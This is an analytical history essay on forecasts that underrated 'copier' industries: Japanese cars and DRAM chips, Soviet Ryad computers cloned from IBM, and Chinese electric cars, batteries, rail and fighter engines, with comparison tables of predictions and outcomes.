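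The Toyota Crown was unfit for American roads in 1959, as Toyota itself agreed, but a forecast that the company could not build a suitable car would have been proved wrong within about six years. In 1965 Toyota began shipping a version of its Corona designed for the United States, and that year it added an automatic gearbox. Its engineers had been working on the gearbox since Eiji Toyoda, one of the company's managers, studied at Ford in 1950. The number of Toyota dealers in the United States rose from 200 in late 1964 to 606 in 1966. Exports to the United States reached 98,000 vehicles in 1968 and 404,000 in 1971, according to Toyota's *Expansion of Sales Systems in Japan and Development of Markets*.

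American car makers had beaten back imports once before. In 1959 they launched their own small cars, and by 1962 imports from all countries had fallen below 5 per cent of the market. The American models then grew bigger and more expensive, and by 1968 imports had passed 10 per cent, as Motor Sport's *American Comment* recounts. In 1970 John De Lorean, the general manager of Chevrolet, expected a new set of small American cars to cut the imports' share from 14 per cent to 8 or 9 per cent, according to Papers Past's *The U.S. Car Market “Subcompacts” to Stem the Flow of Foreign Cars*. The imports' share was about 15 per cent in 1971. De Lorean based his forecast on the new cars, not on any claim about copying.

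Japanese makes had about 4 per cent of the American car market in 1970, about a fifth in 1980 and over a quarter in 1990, even though Japan had limited its car exports to the United States since 1981. Sharp rises in petrol prices in 1973 and 1979 helped by making small cars more attractive, but Japanese cars were also better made by then.

*The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), by James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos, gives the clearest comparison of American and Japanese car plants. In the mid-1980s, a General Motors plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed 31 hours of labour to assemble a car and left 130 assembly defects per 100 cars. Toyota's Takaoka plant needed 16 hours and left 45 defects. Toyota also ran a joint venture in a General Motors factory that had closed in Fremont, California, mostly with the factory's former workers. That plant needed 19 hours and left 45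 defects, so Japanese workers did not explain Toyota's advantage.

### What the licensee learned

Toyota had developed these methods because it was poor. Its production engineer Taiichi Ohno worked with a few second-hand American presses, which stamp car panels out of sheet steel. American firms kept a press on one panel for months, because specialists needed a day to change the heavy dies that shape the steel. Toyota sold too few cars to do the same. Ohno had his workers practise changing dies until, by the late 1950s, it took three minutes.

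He then found that small batches cost less per part than large ones, because they required no warehouse of spare panels and a faulty die ruined a few panels instead of thousands. A bad part now stopped the work within hours, so the workers had a reason to find the cause. The presses were the same as Detroit's, so an engineer who looked only at the equipment would have seen nothing new.

Other Japanese firms started with foreign licences, as Nissan did when it built British Austin cars in the 1950s. *Manufacturing*, a study for the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment (1983), reports that Japanese robot makers began by importing American and European technology, but that by the early 1980s General Electric was building robots under licence from Hitachi. It also describes how Japanese electronics firms learned quality control from American engineers and then went further, for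 instance by making workers responsible for the quality of their own work. In the United States, a separate department usually inspected the work, and managers often regarded its staff as obstacles to production.

A licence gives a company the drawings and methods that exist when it is signed. Outsiders can learn what the company's workers discover afterwards only by studying its factories. Japanese factories had struggled with a licensed German aircraft engine during the Second World War, but by 1980 production was what they did best. Analysts who still thought of Japan as a manufacturer of other people's designs had little reason to study its production methods.

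### Memory chips

American firms invented dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, the chip that holds the data a computer is working on. In 1977 Hewlett-Packard began using DRAMs that stored about 16,000 bits each. Its American suppliers could not make enough good chips, so the company somewhat reluctantly bought from Japan too.

On 25 March 1980 Richard Anderson, a Hewlett-Packard executive, compared Japanese and American chips at a seminar in Washington. He did not name the suppliers, but the Office of Technology Assessment said they were probably Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC from Japan and Intel, Mostek and Texas Instruments from the United States.

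| Supplier | Chips failing inspection on arrival | Failures per thousand hours of use |
|---|---|---|
| Japan 1 | 0% | 0.010% |
| Japan 2 | 0% | 0.019% |
| Japan 3 | 0% | 0.012% |
| United States 1 | 0.19% | 0.090% |
| United States 2 | 0.11% | 0.059% |
| United States 3 | 0.19% | 0.267% |

On average, the American chips failed in use ten times as often as the Japanese ones, and the best American supplier did three times worse than the worst Japanese one. American chip makers were at first enraged, according to *Thoughts about the Art Fong narrative memoir* (House, 2012). Hewlett-Packard had feuded with Texas Instruments and competed with Intel, so the speech looked like a vendetta. It also had an obvious interest in making its suppliers improve. The industry still accepted Hewlett-Packard's test results.

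The gap narrowed quickly. Hewlett-Packard also ran chips for a while before use to find those that would fail early. The share of its American chips that failed this test fell from 0.97 per cent in the first half of 1980 to 0.35 per cent in the second, while the Japanese average stayed at about 0.25 per cent. In a separate survey of chip buyers for the congressional study, Japanese 16,000-bit chips were again better, but the American versions of an older 4,000-bit chip were better than the one Japanese make included. Japanese firms led in the newest mass-produced memory chip in 1980, a narrower lead than the alarm of that year suggested.

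It was still enough to win the DRAM market. Japanese firms' share of world sales rose from under a third in the late 1970s to about three-quarters by 1986, when they also passed American firms in total chip sales.

*Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) follows Intel, which had brought the first successful DRAM to market in 1970, through these years. Into the early 1980s, Intel's leaders attributed Japanese success mostly to government subsidies, cheap capital and a closed home market. The American who ran Intel's Tokyo office kept reporting that Japanese factories had higher yields, meaning that a larger share of their chips worked. "Nobody believed him, including me," Eugene Flath, Intel's head of component production, said later.

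Intel wanted to hire Japanese firms to make its older chips, so from the autumn of 1983 its engineers visited their factories. They found yields, the share of chips that work, of around 90 per cent. Intel had doubled its own yields by mid-1984, but only to about 50 per cent. For the same cost per batch, a working chip costs about 80 per cent more at Intel's yield than at the Japanese one. The factories belonged to second-tier firms hoping for Intel's business, so they may have shown the engineers their best production lines. Across the industry in 1986, Japanese yields averaged about 75 per cent and American ones about 60.

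The executives' explanations had some basis. From late 1984 Japanese firms cut the price of another kind of memory chip by 90 per cent in nine months, and Intel's accountants calculated that the firms were selling below cost. A Hitachi sales office in Denver issued a flyer instructing salesmen to keep undercutting Intel by 10 per cent and adding, "Don't quit until you win!" In 1986 Japan agreed to a minimum price and to open a fifth of its own chip market to American firms. But subsidies do not explain well why Japanese chips failed less often, and executives who were satisfied with their explanation of Japan's prices had less reason to ask about its factories.

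Intel stopped making DRAMs in 1985, as most American firms did, and lost $200 million in 1986. Craig Barrett, its new head of manufacturing, closed eight factories and adopted Japanese methods in the rest. His engineers added their own method, "copy exactly", in which every factory reproduced the development line's process in full detail. By the early 1990s Intel's factories were as productive as its main Japanese competitors', and in 1992 it was the largest chip maker in the world. Lécuyer also credits Intel's move into microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, just as personal computers became popular, and its decision to stop letting other firms make its new designs.

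The Japanese company NEC was licensed to make Intel's microprocessors, and in the mid-1980s it brought out its own compatible family, which was faster. Intel sued, alleging that NEC had stolen its microcode, the instructions built into the chip. In 1989 the judge held that copyright covers microcode but found that NEC had not infringed Intel's. Lécuyer writes that the case was decided in Intel's favour, which is true only of the ruling that microcode can be copyrighted.

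### Who was good at imitating

Edwin Mansfield, the economist who had measured what imitation costs American firms, turned to Japan in the mid-1980s. His *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (1988) compares 30 Japanese firms with 30 American firms of similar size in the same industries. Each firm reported how much time and money it had spent on its new products between 1975 and 1985. Mansfield distinguished products based on a firm's own technology from those based on outside technology.

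The Japanese firms were much faster and cheaper than the Americans when they used outside technology, but there was no significant difference when both used their own. A Japanese firm needed about 25 per cent less time and 50 per cent less money for a product based on outside technology than for one based on its own. An American firm needed almost as much time and money with outside technology as with its own.

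This seems to conflict with Mansfield's earlier finding that American imitators spent about 65 per cent of what the original had cost. But the earlier study compared a copy with the product it copied, while the later one compared a firm's borrowed projects with its own inventions.

Japanese firms spent 44 per cent of the cost of an innovation on tooling and factory equipment, compared with 23 per cent for American firms. American firms spent 17 per cent on marketing before launch, compared with 8 per cent for Japanese firms. When Japanese firms worked from another firm's product, they tended to alter its design and make it much cheaper to produce, while American firms tended to look for a better way to sell it. Japanese firms spent about two-thirds of their research money on processes and one-third on products, and American firms did the reverse.

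Mansfield's figures support part of the imitation judgement. Japanese firms did rely on outside technology, and their advantage over American firms in speed and cost came from using it. He also found that applied research had earned higher returns in Japan than in the United States, but he found no sign that basic research had. None of this supports the ceiling claim. Japanese firms matched American firms on speed and cost when they developed their own technology, although the study did not measure how important the resulting inventions were. By the 1980s, skill at using outside technology was enough for Japanese firms to take markets from the firms that had invented it.

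American firms' weakness at borrowing mattered as much as Japan's strength. In 1983 Harvey Brooks, a Harvard specialist in science policy, told Congress that the United States "may have lost the art of creative imitation". Nathan Rosenberg and Edward Steinmueller took up the problem in a 1988 paper on why Americans were such poor imitators. *Can Americans learn to become better imitators?* (Rosenberg 1994) gives one reason, which is that until shortly before he wrote, Americans had not known there was much in Japanese industry worth imitating. They had first attributed its success to cheap labour, then dismissed it as the easy growth of a "mere imitator", and later blamed government targeting of industries. Rosenberg accepts that each explanation may have been partly true at some point, but argues that together they delayed careful study of Japanese factories.

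Once Japanese firms had improved on American methods, American firms had to learn from them, and managers who believed that copiers have nothing to teach were slow to start. Judging Japanese firms to be imitators was therefore harmful in a way that a wrong forecast usually is not. Intel's treatment of its Tokyo manager fits this account.

### Refining and inventing

A milder judgement was that Japan could refine other people's inventions but make few of its own. In 1976 the economists Merton Peck and Shuji Tamura described Japanese industrial research as mostly "low-risk and short-term projects". Mansfield found that by 1985 Japanese firms were spending about as large a share of their research money on risky and long-term projects as American firms were. They still spent a smaller share on entirely new products and processes, about a third compared with almost half in the United States.

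Patent data support the same conclusion. The National Academies' *Japan's Growing Technological Capability* (1992) reports that Japanese patenting in the United States, adjusted for population, rose by more than 650 per cent between the mid-1960s and the early 1980s, far more than that of any other industrial country. A patent can protect a trivial improvement, so the figure is better evidence of effort than of important inventions, but Japan produced those too. In 1984 Fujio Masuoka of Toshiba presented flash memory, which keeps its data without power, and by 1988 Intel was selling a version of it.

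The economist David Flath argues in *Japanese Technology Policy* (1998) that Japan's preference for refinement was partly a result of policy. In his account, Japan, as a late developer, chose laws that spread existing discoveries quickly. Its patent system made inventors disclose early and license on easy terms, which weakened the incentive to attempt major inventions but probably did little to discourage minor ones. If he is right, what foreigners took for a lack of talent was partly a response to incentives, and it could change when the incentives did.

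### The Fifth Generation

The claim that Japan's technology came from abroad was especially strong for computers. Fujitsu and Hitachi sold large machines that ran IBM's software, and in June 1982 the FBI charged employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric with trying to buy stolen IBM secrets from an undercover operation. Hitachi pleaded guilty the next year.

That same spring Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had started a ten-year project meant, among other things, to answer the charge that Japan only copied. It was called the Fifth Generation because its planners counted four earlier generations of computer hardware. They wanted machines that would reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. The director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed about 40 young researchers from Japanese companies and based the project on logic programming, in which a programmer writes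 down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them through a series of logical inferences. The plan was for many processors working in parallel to make between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, at least a thousand times as many as existing machines could.

In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan's Fifth Generation project could give it the lead in the world computer industry, and they called for an American national effort in response. Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists, and had co-founded companies that sold them, so he stood to gain from such an effort. But readers who had watched Japan take the market for televisions, cars and memory chips had reason to believe the warning.

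In response, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a Strategic Computing programme in 1983 that spent about $1 billion over the next ten years. Britain started the £350 million Alvey programme, and American companies pooled research in a consortium in Texas.

The Japanese project spent about $400 million. By 1992 its researchers had built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and reported speeds of more than 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of their target range. They had also written an operating system and a programming language for the machines, and experimental programs for proving theorems and legal reasoning. They had not built computers that could converse or translate as the planners had hoped, and no company turned the machines into a successful product. In June 1992 Andrew Pollack of the *New York Times* reported, in *'Fifth Generation' Became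 Japan's Lost Generation*, that MITI was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

The project struggled partly because ordinary processors had improved so fast that a standard workstation could run logic programs about as well as one of its special processors. Customers also had little use for a machine that could not run their existing software. Fuchi's team had trained a generation of researchers and advanced the theory of parallel programming. These were worthwhile results for a research project, but they were not what had frightened people in 1983.

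People who had underestimated Japanese cars and chips then overestimated Japanese computers. Toyota and NEC had taken products that already had buyers and made them better and more cheaply. The Fifth Generation researchers were trying to invent both a new kind of computer and the uses for it, and success at improving existing products was weak evidence that they would succeed. Their failure doesn't show that Japan was unable to invent. American firms lost heavily on specialised AI computers in the late 1980s for much the same reason, and the US Strategic Computing programme did not produce the thinking machines it had promised either.

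| Who and when | What the judgement rested on | Prediction or claim | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dulles, 1954 | The goods Japan then made | No big American market for Japan | Japan in surplus with the US from 1965 | Underestimate, no date given |
| De Lorean, 1970 | New small American cars | Imports fall to 8–9% of the US market | About 15% in 1971 | Underestimate, 6 to 7 points, unrelated to copying |
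| Intel managers, early 1980s | Belief in subsidies and a closed market | Japanese yields not really higher | Japan about 75%, US about 60% in 1986 | Underestimate, no figure given |
| Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983 | MITI's plan, Japan's record in other industries | Japan could take the lead in computing | Prototypes only by 1992 | Overcorrection, no figure given |

The Japanese project in the last row failed because its machines lost to cheap general-purpose processors, which American and Japanese firms were already improving for other customers. The American programmes did little to cause that failure. This weakens the objection that Feigenbaum and McCorduck were describing what might happen if the United States did nothing, and that it then acted.

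## Soviet computers copied from IBM, 1967 to 1991

In 1972 the Soviet Union and its allies began producing computers that, like Fujitsu's and Hitachi's, ran IBM's software. By 1984 the Japanese firms were using the same advanced kind of chip as IBM's top models, while the Soviet bloc's large computers were still seven or eight years behind. Western analysts who expected the Soviet copies to lag were right, though copying was only one of their reasons for expecting it.

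### Soviet computing before the copies

Soviet engineers started close to the leaders. In 1951 they finished the MESM, the first computer in continental Europe to store its program in memory, two years after Britain had one. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) describes how the gap then widened. American firms found a huge market in business record-keeping, while Soviet officials saw computers mainly as tools for scientists and engineers. The first large commercial computer to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes appeared in the United States in 1958. The main Soviet military computer did not get a transistor version until late 1964.

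The best Soviet machine, the BESM-6 from Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow, could do about a million operations a second. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in series production. But it only matched the CDC 3600, an American machine already well behind the CDC 6600 of 1963–64, and slow memory and unreliable disks and printers held it back further.

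The Soviets used the Ural-10 series for business records. It had three models, and a program written for a smaller one would also run on a larger one. They probably built fewer than 1,000 of these computers. IBM began producing its own compatible family, the System/360, at about the same time and had built more than 35,000 by 1970. Goodman thinks the Ural-10's counterpart was an earlier IBM series from 1960–61, which puts the Ural-10 four or five years behind.

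### The choice of IBM

In 1966 the Soviet economic plan called for a new family of compatible computers, known as Ryad ("series") or the Unified System (ES). Officials first gave the job to Lebedev's institute, whose scientists were sceptical of IBM's System/360 and did little. In February 1967 officials turned to V. K. Levin, an engineer at another Moscow design bureau, and gave him six months to produce a plan based on IBM's design. Levin defends the choice in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*.

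Software was a large part of the argument for copying IBM. Soviet programmers wrote mostly in numeric code for a particular machine, and users altered their machines so much that two computers of the same model often could not share a program. IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars on programs that would run on any faithful copy. Levin recalls that nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to write equivalent software. In January 1967 an official commission insisted on copying the foreign machine's structure exactly so that its programs would work.

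The CIA later thought the Soviets had chosen IBM's design partly for its software but even more to avoid risk, because the design had already succeeded. Some prominent Soviet computer scientists wanted to develop domestic designs instead. Others preferred similar machines from ICL in Britain or Siemens in Germany, but the government did not find the foreign currency for a licence in time. It settled on IBM at the end of 1969.

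The new machines replaced the Minsk-32 and M-222 in the factories at Minsk and Kazan, but the BESM-6 stayed in production until 1987.

### Three generations

Davis and Goodman's *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) describes these computers as "effectively a reverse engineering" of the System/360. A year later Goodman preferred "functional duplication", because most of the machines used the same instructions and data formats as IBM's but had different circuits. East Germany went furthest in copying the hardware. Its engineers took IBM equipment apart and spent at least 7,000 person-years developing the ES-1040 to the prototype stage, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977).

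Series production began in late 1972. M. Rakovskiy, a senior Soviet planner, had hinted at 12,000 to 15,000 machines by 1975, but the bloc built about 1,700. The ES-1030's designers had aimed for 100,000 operations a second, but the machine reached 60,000 to 70,000 and usually had a quarter of the planned memory.

Software also took longer than the planners had hoped. In the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), Western experts judged that adapting IBM's operating systems had taken about as long as IBM had needed to write them. Soviet engineers seem to have tried using IBM's microcode at first, but their circuits ran at different speeds, so they had to write new microcode. The system's messages stayed in English, so some operators worked with a dictionary.

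The table compares the Soviet families with the IBM families they followed. The Soviet speeds are mostly CIA estimates or figures from Soviet publications. The CIA thought the published figures were optimistic.

| Soviet family | In production | Operations per second | IBM family | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryad-1 | From late 1972 | ES-1020: 15,000–17,000; ES-1040: 250,000–300,000 | System/360, 1965 | 7–8 years |
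| Ryad-2 | From 1977–79 | ES-1035: 160,000; ES-1060: 1 million | System/370, 1970–71 | 7–8 years |
| Ryad-3 | From about 1984 | ES-1036: 400,000 | Probably the 303X and 43XX, 1978–79 | 5–6 years |

The last row is the least certain, because the CIA only suspected which IBM machines the Soviets were following. Based on these dates, the lag grew from four or five years with the Ural-10 to seven or eight with Ryad-1, and then stopped growing.

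The fastest Soviet models lagged further behind IBM than the first ones had. The ES-1065, in production by 1982, could do 3 million operations a second, but IBM had been delivering a machine of roughly that speed, the System/370 Model 168, since 1973. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) added about four years to the lag in large computers to allow for the quantity, quality and cost of Soviet production. The Soviets were about ten years behind in high-performance disk drives.

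The lag fits the formula for copying given earlier, except that the Soviet bloc, unlike Mansfield's firms, needed as long as the original developer had, in Goodman's judgement. Levin started about two years after IBM delivered its first System/360, and production began about five and a half years later, for a total lag of about seven and a half years. IBM had already delivered the System/370 before the first Ryad went into series production.

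### Chips

The first Ryad computers used logic chips that matched, pin for pin, the 7400 series from the American firm Texas Instruments. At first, the published circuit diagrams were identical. Later Soviet versions had an extra transistor in each circuit to keep it from slowing down. American factories solved the same problem by adding gold to precise spots on the chip, which the Soviets probably could not yet do.

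By 1985 the CIA had identified 20 types of Soviet microprocessor and thought that most were modelled on American ones. The copies it could date had appeared four to seven years after the originals. The CIA estimated that a team would need one to four years to work out how an American microprocessor was made, but that a novice could duplicate a program at once. Soviet engineers could also design chips themselves. An American firm that examined a Soviet chip in 1978 found evidence of original design.

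Manufacturing was harder than design. Firms outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. Chip makers learn which steps cause defects by making chips in very large numbers, so low output also slowed improvement.

Buying a foreign factory did not solve the problem either. In December 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a complete plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, which stores data in magnetically coated wires. The firm itself stopped making such memory that year. The plant could in theory produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months. According to the CIA's information, the cause was poor Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

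### How accurate Western estimates were

Western estimates from the mid-1980s differ widely on how far the Soviets lagged in computing. The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* contains a National Intelligence Estimate that put them as much as 15 years behind in some vital areas. The CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985) put the hardware lag at four to ten years. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates covered different areas of computing. In March 1985 the CIA put the lag at three to five years for memory chips, four to six for microprocessors and small computers, and seven to eight for large computers.

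Accounts by Soviet engineers support the general picture. In *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, Przhijalkovskiy, the programme's former chief designer, says that Soviet factories did not mass-produce gate arrays, large chips that a maker can wire up for different uses, until the end of the Ryad-3 period. The top computers from IBM, Fujitsu, Hitachi and the American firm Amdahl already had them in 1984. Production of ES computers continued until 1998 and totalled a little over 15,000, about as many as Rakovskiy had hinted at for the first five years.

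| Who and when | What the judgement rested on | Prediction or claim | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman, 1979 | The bloc's resources and central control | Long-term prospects "fairly bright" | Large computers 7–8 years behind in 1985 | Overestimate, no figure given |
| CIA, 1980 | Slow copying, weak chips, commitment to IBM designs | Late-1980s computers like Western ones of the early 1970s | Ryad-3 probably like IBM's of the late 1970s | Underestimate, about 6 years |
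| CIA, March 1985 | Weak chips, central planning, secrecy | Further behind throughout the 1980s | No mass-produced gate arrays until the end of Ryad-3 | None |

The 1980 forecast was too harsh if it referred to the newest Soviet computers, but it looks about right if it referred to the ones most people were using, since the CIA expected Ryad-1 and Ryad-2 machines to dominate past the mid-1980s. Goodman was too generous, though he described the industry's problems in detail and expected Soviet users to remain worse off than American ones.

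In 1985 the CIA also gave the Soviets about an even chance of a major breakthrough in a field such as optical computing, which uses light instead of electric current. No breakthrough came in time to save Soviet computing. That single outcome doesn't prove the odds were wrong, but the forecast shows that the analysts thought Soviet scientists were capable of invention.

The CIA's correct forecasts are only weak support for the imitation judgement. In 1985 it listed central planning, excessive secrecy, production quotas and poor customer service as causes of the Soviet lag in computing. It thought that copying mostly helped, and that Western factories or detailed production know-how could narrow a particular gap, at least for a time. Its 1980 report came closer to the imitation judgement by linking the growing lag to the bloc's commitment to follow IBM.

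### Why the copies stayed behind

Goodman said Japanese firms had the most success with copying IBM's architecture. Since the strategy worked in Japan, its failure in the Soviet Union must be largely due to Soviet conditions.

Soviet computer makers faced less pressure from their customers. American chip makers had improved quickly in 1980 because Hewlett-Packard could buy from Japan instead, but Soviet institutes had to take the computers that planners assigned to them. Soviet factory managers had to meet a quota of processors, so they gave disks and printers lower priority and put little effort into repairs. A repair that took hours or days in the United States could take a year. Goodman quotes a Soviet report on an institute in Uzbekistan that had run its ES-1020 for three years without air conditioning. The computer kept overheating and worked three hours a day instead of the expected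 fifteen.

Levin recalls that most Soviet computer users in the mid-1960s were not dissatisfied, and that few if any could name a problem that urgently needed a computer.

Poor components also held the copies back, partly because the military took the best chips first. East Germany had better access to Western parts and to West German manufacturers. Its ES-1040 was reliable, ran an unmodified IBM operating system and was somewhat faster than the closest IBM model, though by the end of 1975 the factory was making only about 100 a year. A planned economy could therefore make a good copy in small numbers if it had good parts.

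Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries through a committee called COCOM, as the United States now restricts sales of chips to China. The controls must have made parts and machinery harder to get, but nobody has measured the delay well. The Soviets still obtained machines for most steps of chip making, legally or illegally. The Yerevan plant suggests that even unrestricted sales would not have closed the gap.

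The Soviets had also chosen a product that kept changing. Tupolev's engineers copied one bomber, the B-29, and their next aircraft did not need to take its parts. But a customer with programs written for Ryad-1 needed a Ryad-2 that would run them, and new IBM software would run only on machines that followed IBM's latest changes. Each generation of copies therefore committed the bloc to copying IBM's next one. The bloc could not start until IBM had released the new design, and then needed years to reproduce it. Meanwhile, IBM was moving parts of its operating system into secret microcode, which the CIA expected the Soviets to try to steal.

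Copying can keep the copier behind when it has to stay compatible with the leader's products and takes about as long to copy one generation as the leader takes to bring out the next. Fujitsu and Hitachi also had to stay compatible with IBM, but they could make chips as good as IBM's, and their customers could buy from someone else.

Critics also blame the decision for the loss of Soviet design skill. The CIA reported that it was hard to motivate young programmers to translate IBM software, work they found tedious and uncreative. The factories that switched to Ryad stopped making Soviet designs, and a team that only reproduces someone else's system gets little practice in designing its own.

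Soviet engineers kept designing computers, however. Ryad made up less than a fifth of the value of Soviet computer output in 1975, although much of the rest was military and industrial-control machines. M. A. Kartsev's M-10 averaged more than 5 million operations a second and may have been the most powerful Soviet computer of its time. Lebedev's old institute later built the Elbrus-1, whose design resembled that of a machine from the American firm Burroughs but was more ambitious.

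These machines are the best evidence on whether Soviet computing would have lagged without copying IBM. The institute's next model, the Elbrus-2, was meant to exceed 100 million operations a second and become the first Soviet supercomputer. A Soviet scientist said in September 1983 that nobody had yet built one, and in 1985 the CIA expected one that year at the earliest. The American firm Cray had delivered its first supercomputer in 1976, so the Soviet lag was at least nine years, longer than the lag in the machines copied from IBM.

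## Chinese manufacturing, 2010 to 2026

The CIA had blamed the lag in Soviet computers mostly on the Soviet system, and several writers on China in the early 2010s reasoned similarly. They did not doubt the ability of Chinese engineers, but they thought Chinese politics would keep companies from inventing much. Wadhwa (2013) summarized the idea in its title, *Chinese Can Innovate–But China Can't*.

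### What the doubters said

The best-known version is Harvard Business Review's *Why China Can't Innovate* (2014). Its title is a ceiling claim, but Regina Abrami, William Kirby and Warren McFarlan made a more careful argument in the article. They wrote that the Chinese people had "boundless" capacity to innovate and that the problem was political. Every company with more than 50 employees had to have a Communist Party representative, and a university's party secretary normally outranked its president. They also thought that Chinese companies could earn so much from small improvements that few had a reason to attempt breakthroughs. They praised high-speed rail as proof that the state could reach ambitious goals, and compared China's progress with Japan's after the Second World War. But they doubted that the state would loosen its control enough for China to lead.

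Two months later Vice-President Joe Biden challenged graduating Air Force cadets to "name me one innovative project, one innovative change, one innovative product" from China. According to VOA, he acknowledged that China was graduating six to eight times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. He also recalled that people in the 1990s had expected Japan to "eat our lunch", which suggests he expected fear of China to fade too.

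Biden's claim was about the present, and it was already false. The Chinese pharmacist Hon Lik had developed the first commercially successful e-cigarette a decade earlier, and DJI, a company in Shenzhen, was selling the drone that created a mass market for camera drones. CNN Money's *Joe Biden is wrong. China does innovate* (2014), published the next day, noted that Chinese companies were raising their research spending by up to 20 per cent a year, against 1 to 4 per cent in the United States.

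In 2011 a Bloomberg interviewer named the Chinese car maker BYD as a competitor to Tesla, the electric car maker headed by Elon Musk. Musk laughed and asked, "Have you seen their car?" He said he did not see BYD as a competitor (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk admits BYD cars 'are highly competitive these days'*). He also thought its technology was weak and that it should concentrate on not dying in China (CNBC, *Musk once laughed off BYD as a threat*).

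Musk had some grounds for dismissing BYD. Its best-selling car looked very much like a Toyota Corolla, and its profit fell by more than 90 per cent in 2012. But the interviewer had just mentioned that Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, owned a tenth of BYD, so others had studied the company and reached the opposite conclusion. Like the Americans who laughed at the Toyota Crown, Musk was judging a current car, which was little guide to what its maker would build ten years later.

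### Five industries

The table gives one measure for each of five industries. The car figures come from the companies and the battery shares from SNE Research, a South Korean market analyst.

| Industry | Measure | China | Best elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Fully electric cars sold in 2025 | BYD, 2.26 million | Tesla, 1.64 million |
| Car batteries | Share of the world market in 2025 | CATL and BYD, about 55% | LG Energy Solution, about 9% |
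| High-speed rail | Top scheduled speed on rails | 350 km/h | 320 km/h (France, Japan) |
| Fighter engines | Service life | Perhaps a quarter of the Western figure | Western engines |
| Chipmaking machines | First mass production with extreme ultraviolet light | None by the end of 2025 | 2019 |

BYD first sold more fully electric cars than Tesla in the last quarter of 2023, twelve years after Musk laughed at the company, and first did so over a full year in 2025. Musk had already changed his mind, writing in May 2023, "Their cars are highly competitive these days." These sales do not show whose technology is better, because BYD sells many cheap cars and, according to Fortune (2023), sold 91 per cent of its vehicles in China in the third quarter of 2023.

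Batteries provide better evidence. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Texas discovered lithium iron phosphate, the material used in the cheaper kind of car battery. It holds less energy for its weight than competing materials, and most Western and Korean firms neglected it, while CATL and BYD found ways to pack more of it into a car. In 2023, Ford announced a factory in Michigan to make these batteries with technology licensed from CATL. Subsidies can raise a company's market share, but they do not explain why Ford would pay for CATL's know-how.

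In 2004 and 2005 China ordered high-speed trains from Japanese, French, German and Canadian firms, on condition that they share technology with Chinese factories. Chinese trains reached 350 km/h in regular service in 2008. The railways lowered the top speed in 2011, the year a collision near Wenzhou killed 40 people, and restored it in 2017. This is a clear case of a copier passing its suppliers, but a poor example of a rival being underestimated, because even the *Harvard Business Review* article had singled out the railways for praise.

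Chinese military engines, by contrast, appear to have lagged. The estimate of their service life comes from 19FortyFive's *Not So Mighty Dragon*, which reports an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI. An executive at the engine maker GE Aerospace told FlightGlobal that the engines were "catching up" but were less capable and needed more overhauls. His assessment is more believable because his company wants the US government to pay for a new generation of engines, which gave him little reason to play down the Chinese ones.

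The most advanced chipmaking machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for a working chip by 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic, either of which would mean a lag of about a decade behind ASML.

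### Are modern weapons harder to copy?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) offer a general explanation for lags like the one in engines. Gerschenkron thought that late starters gain by borrowing. Gilli and Gilli accept this for weapons before the First World War, when copying took little specialised skill and the know-how was easy to pick up, but argue that complexity has since removed both advantages. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 uses 5.6 million.

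Any of these parts may interfere with the others, and engineers find the faults by building, testing and repairing. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, skill that people cannot fully write down, so stolen drawings leave out much of what a thief needs. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States tried to remake a warhead material code-named Fogbank, it found few records, and most of the staff who had made it were gone. Recovering the process took about ten years.

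Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's effort to match a British battleship with China's effort to match an American stealth fighter. Britain launched the *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany matched it in three to five years, despite having little more than a decade of experience in building warships. German steelmakers and chemical firms could apply their civilian skills directly to armour and shells. China set out to match the F-22 in the late 1990s, with far more help than Germany had. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, and it obtained the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia. China's J-20 still took about 20 years to develop, as long as the F-22, and entered service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22.

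Unlike Mansfield's imitators, China saved no time by copying, but it did save some money. Gilli and Gilli cite prices of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent, although those prices imply 16 to 30 per cent.

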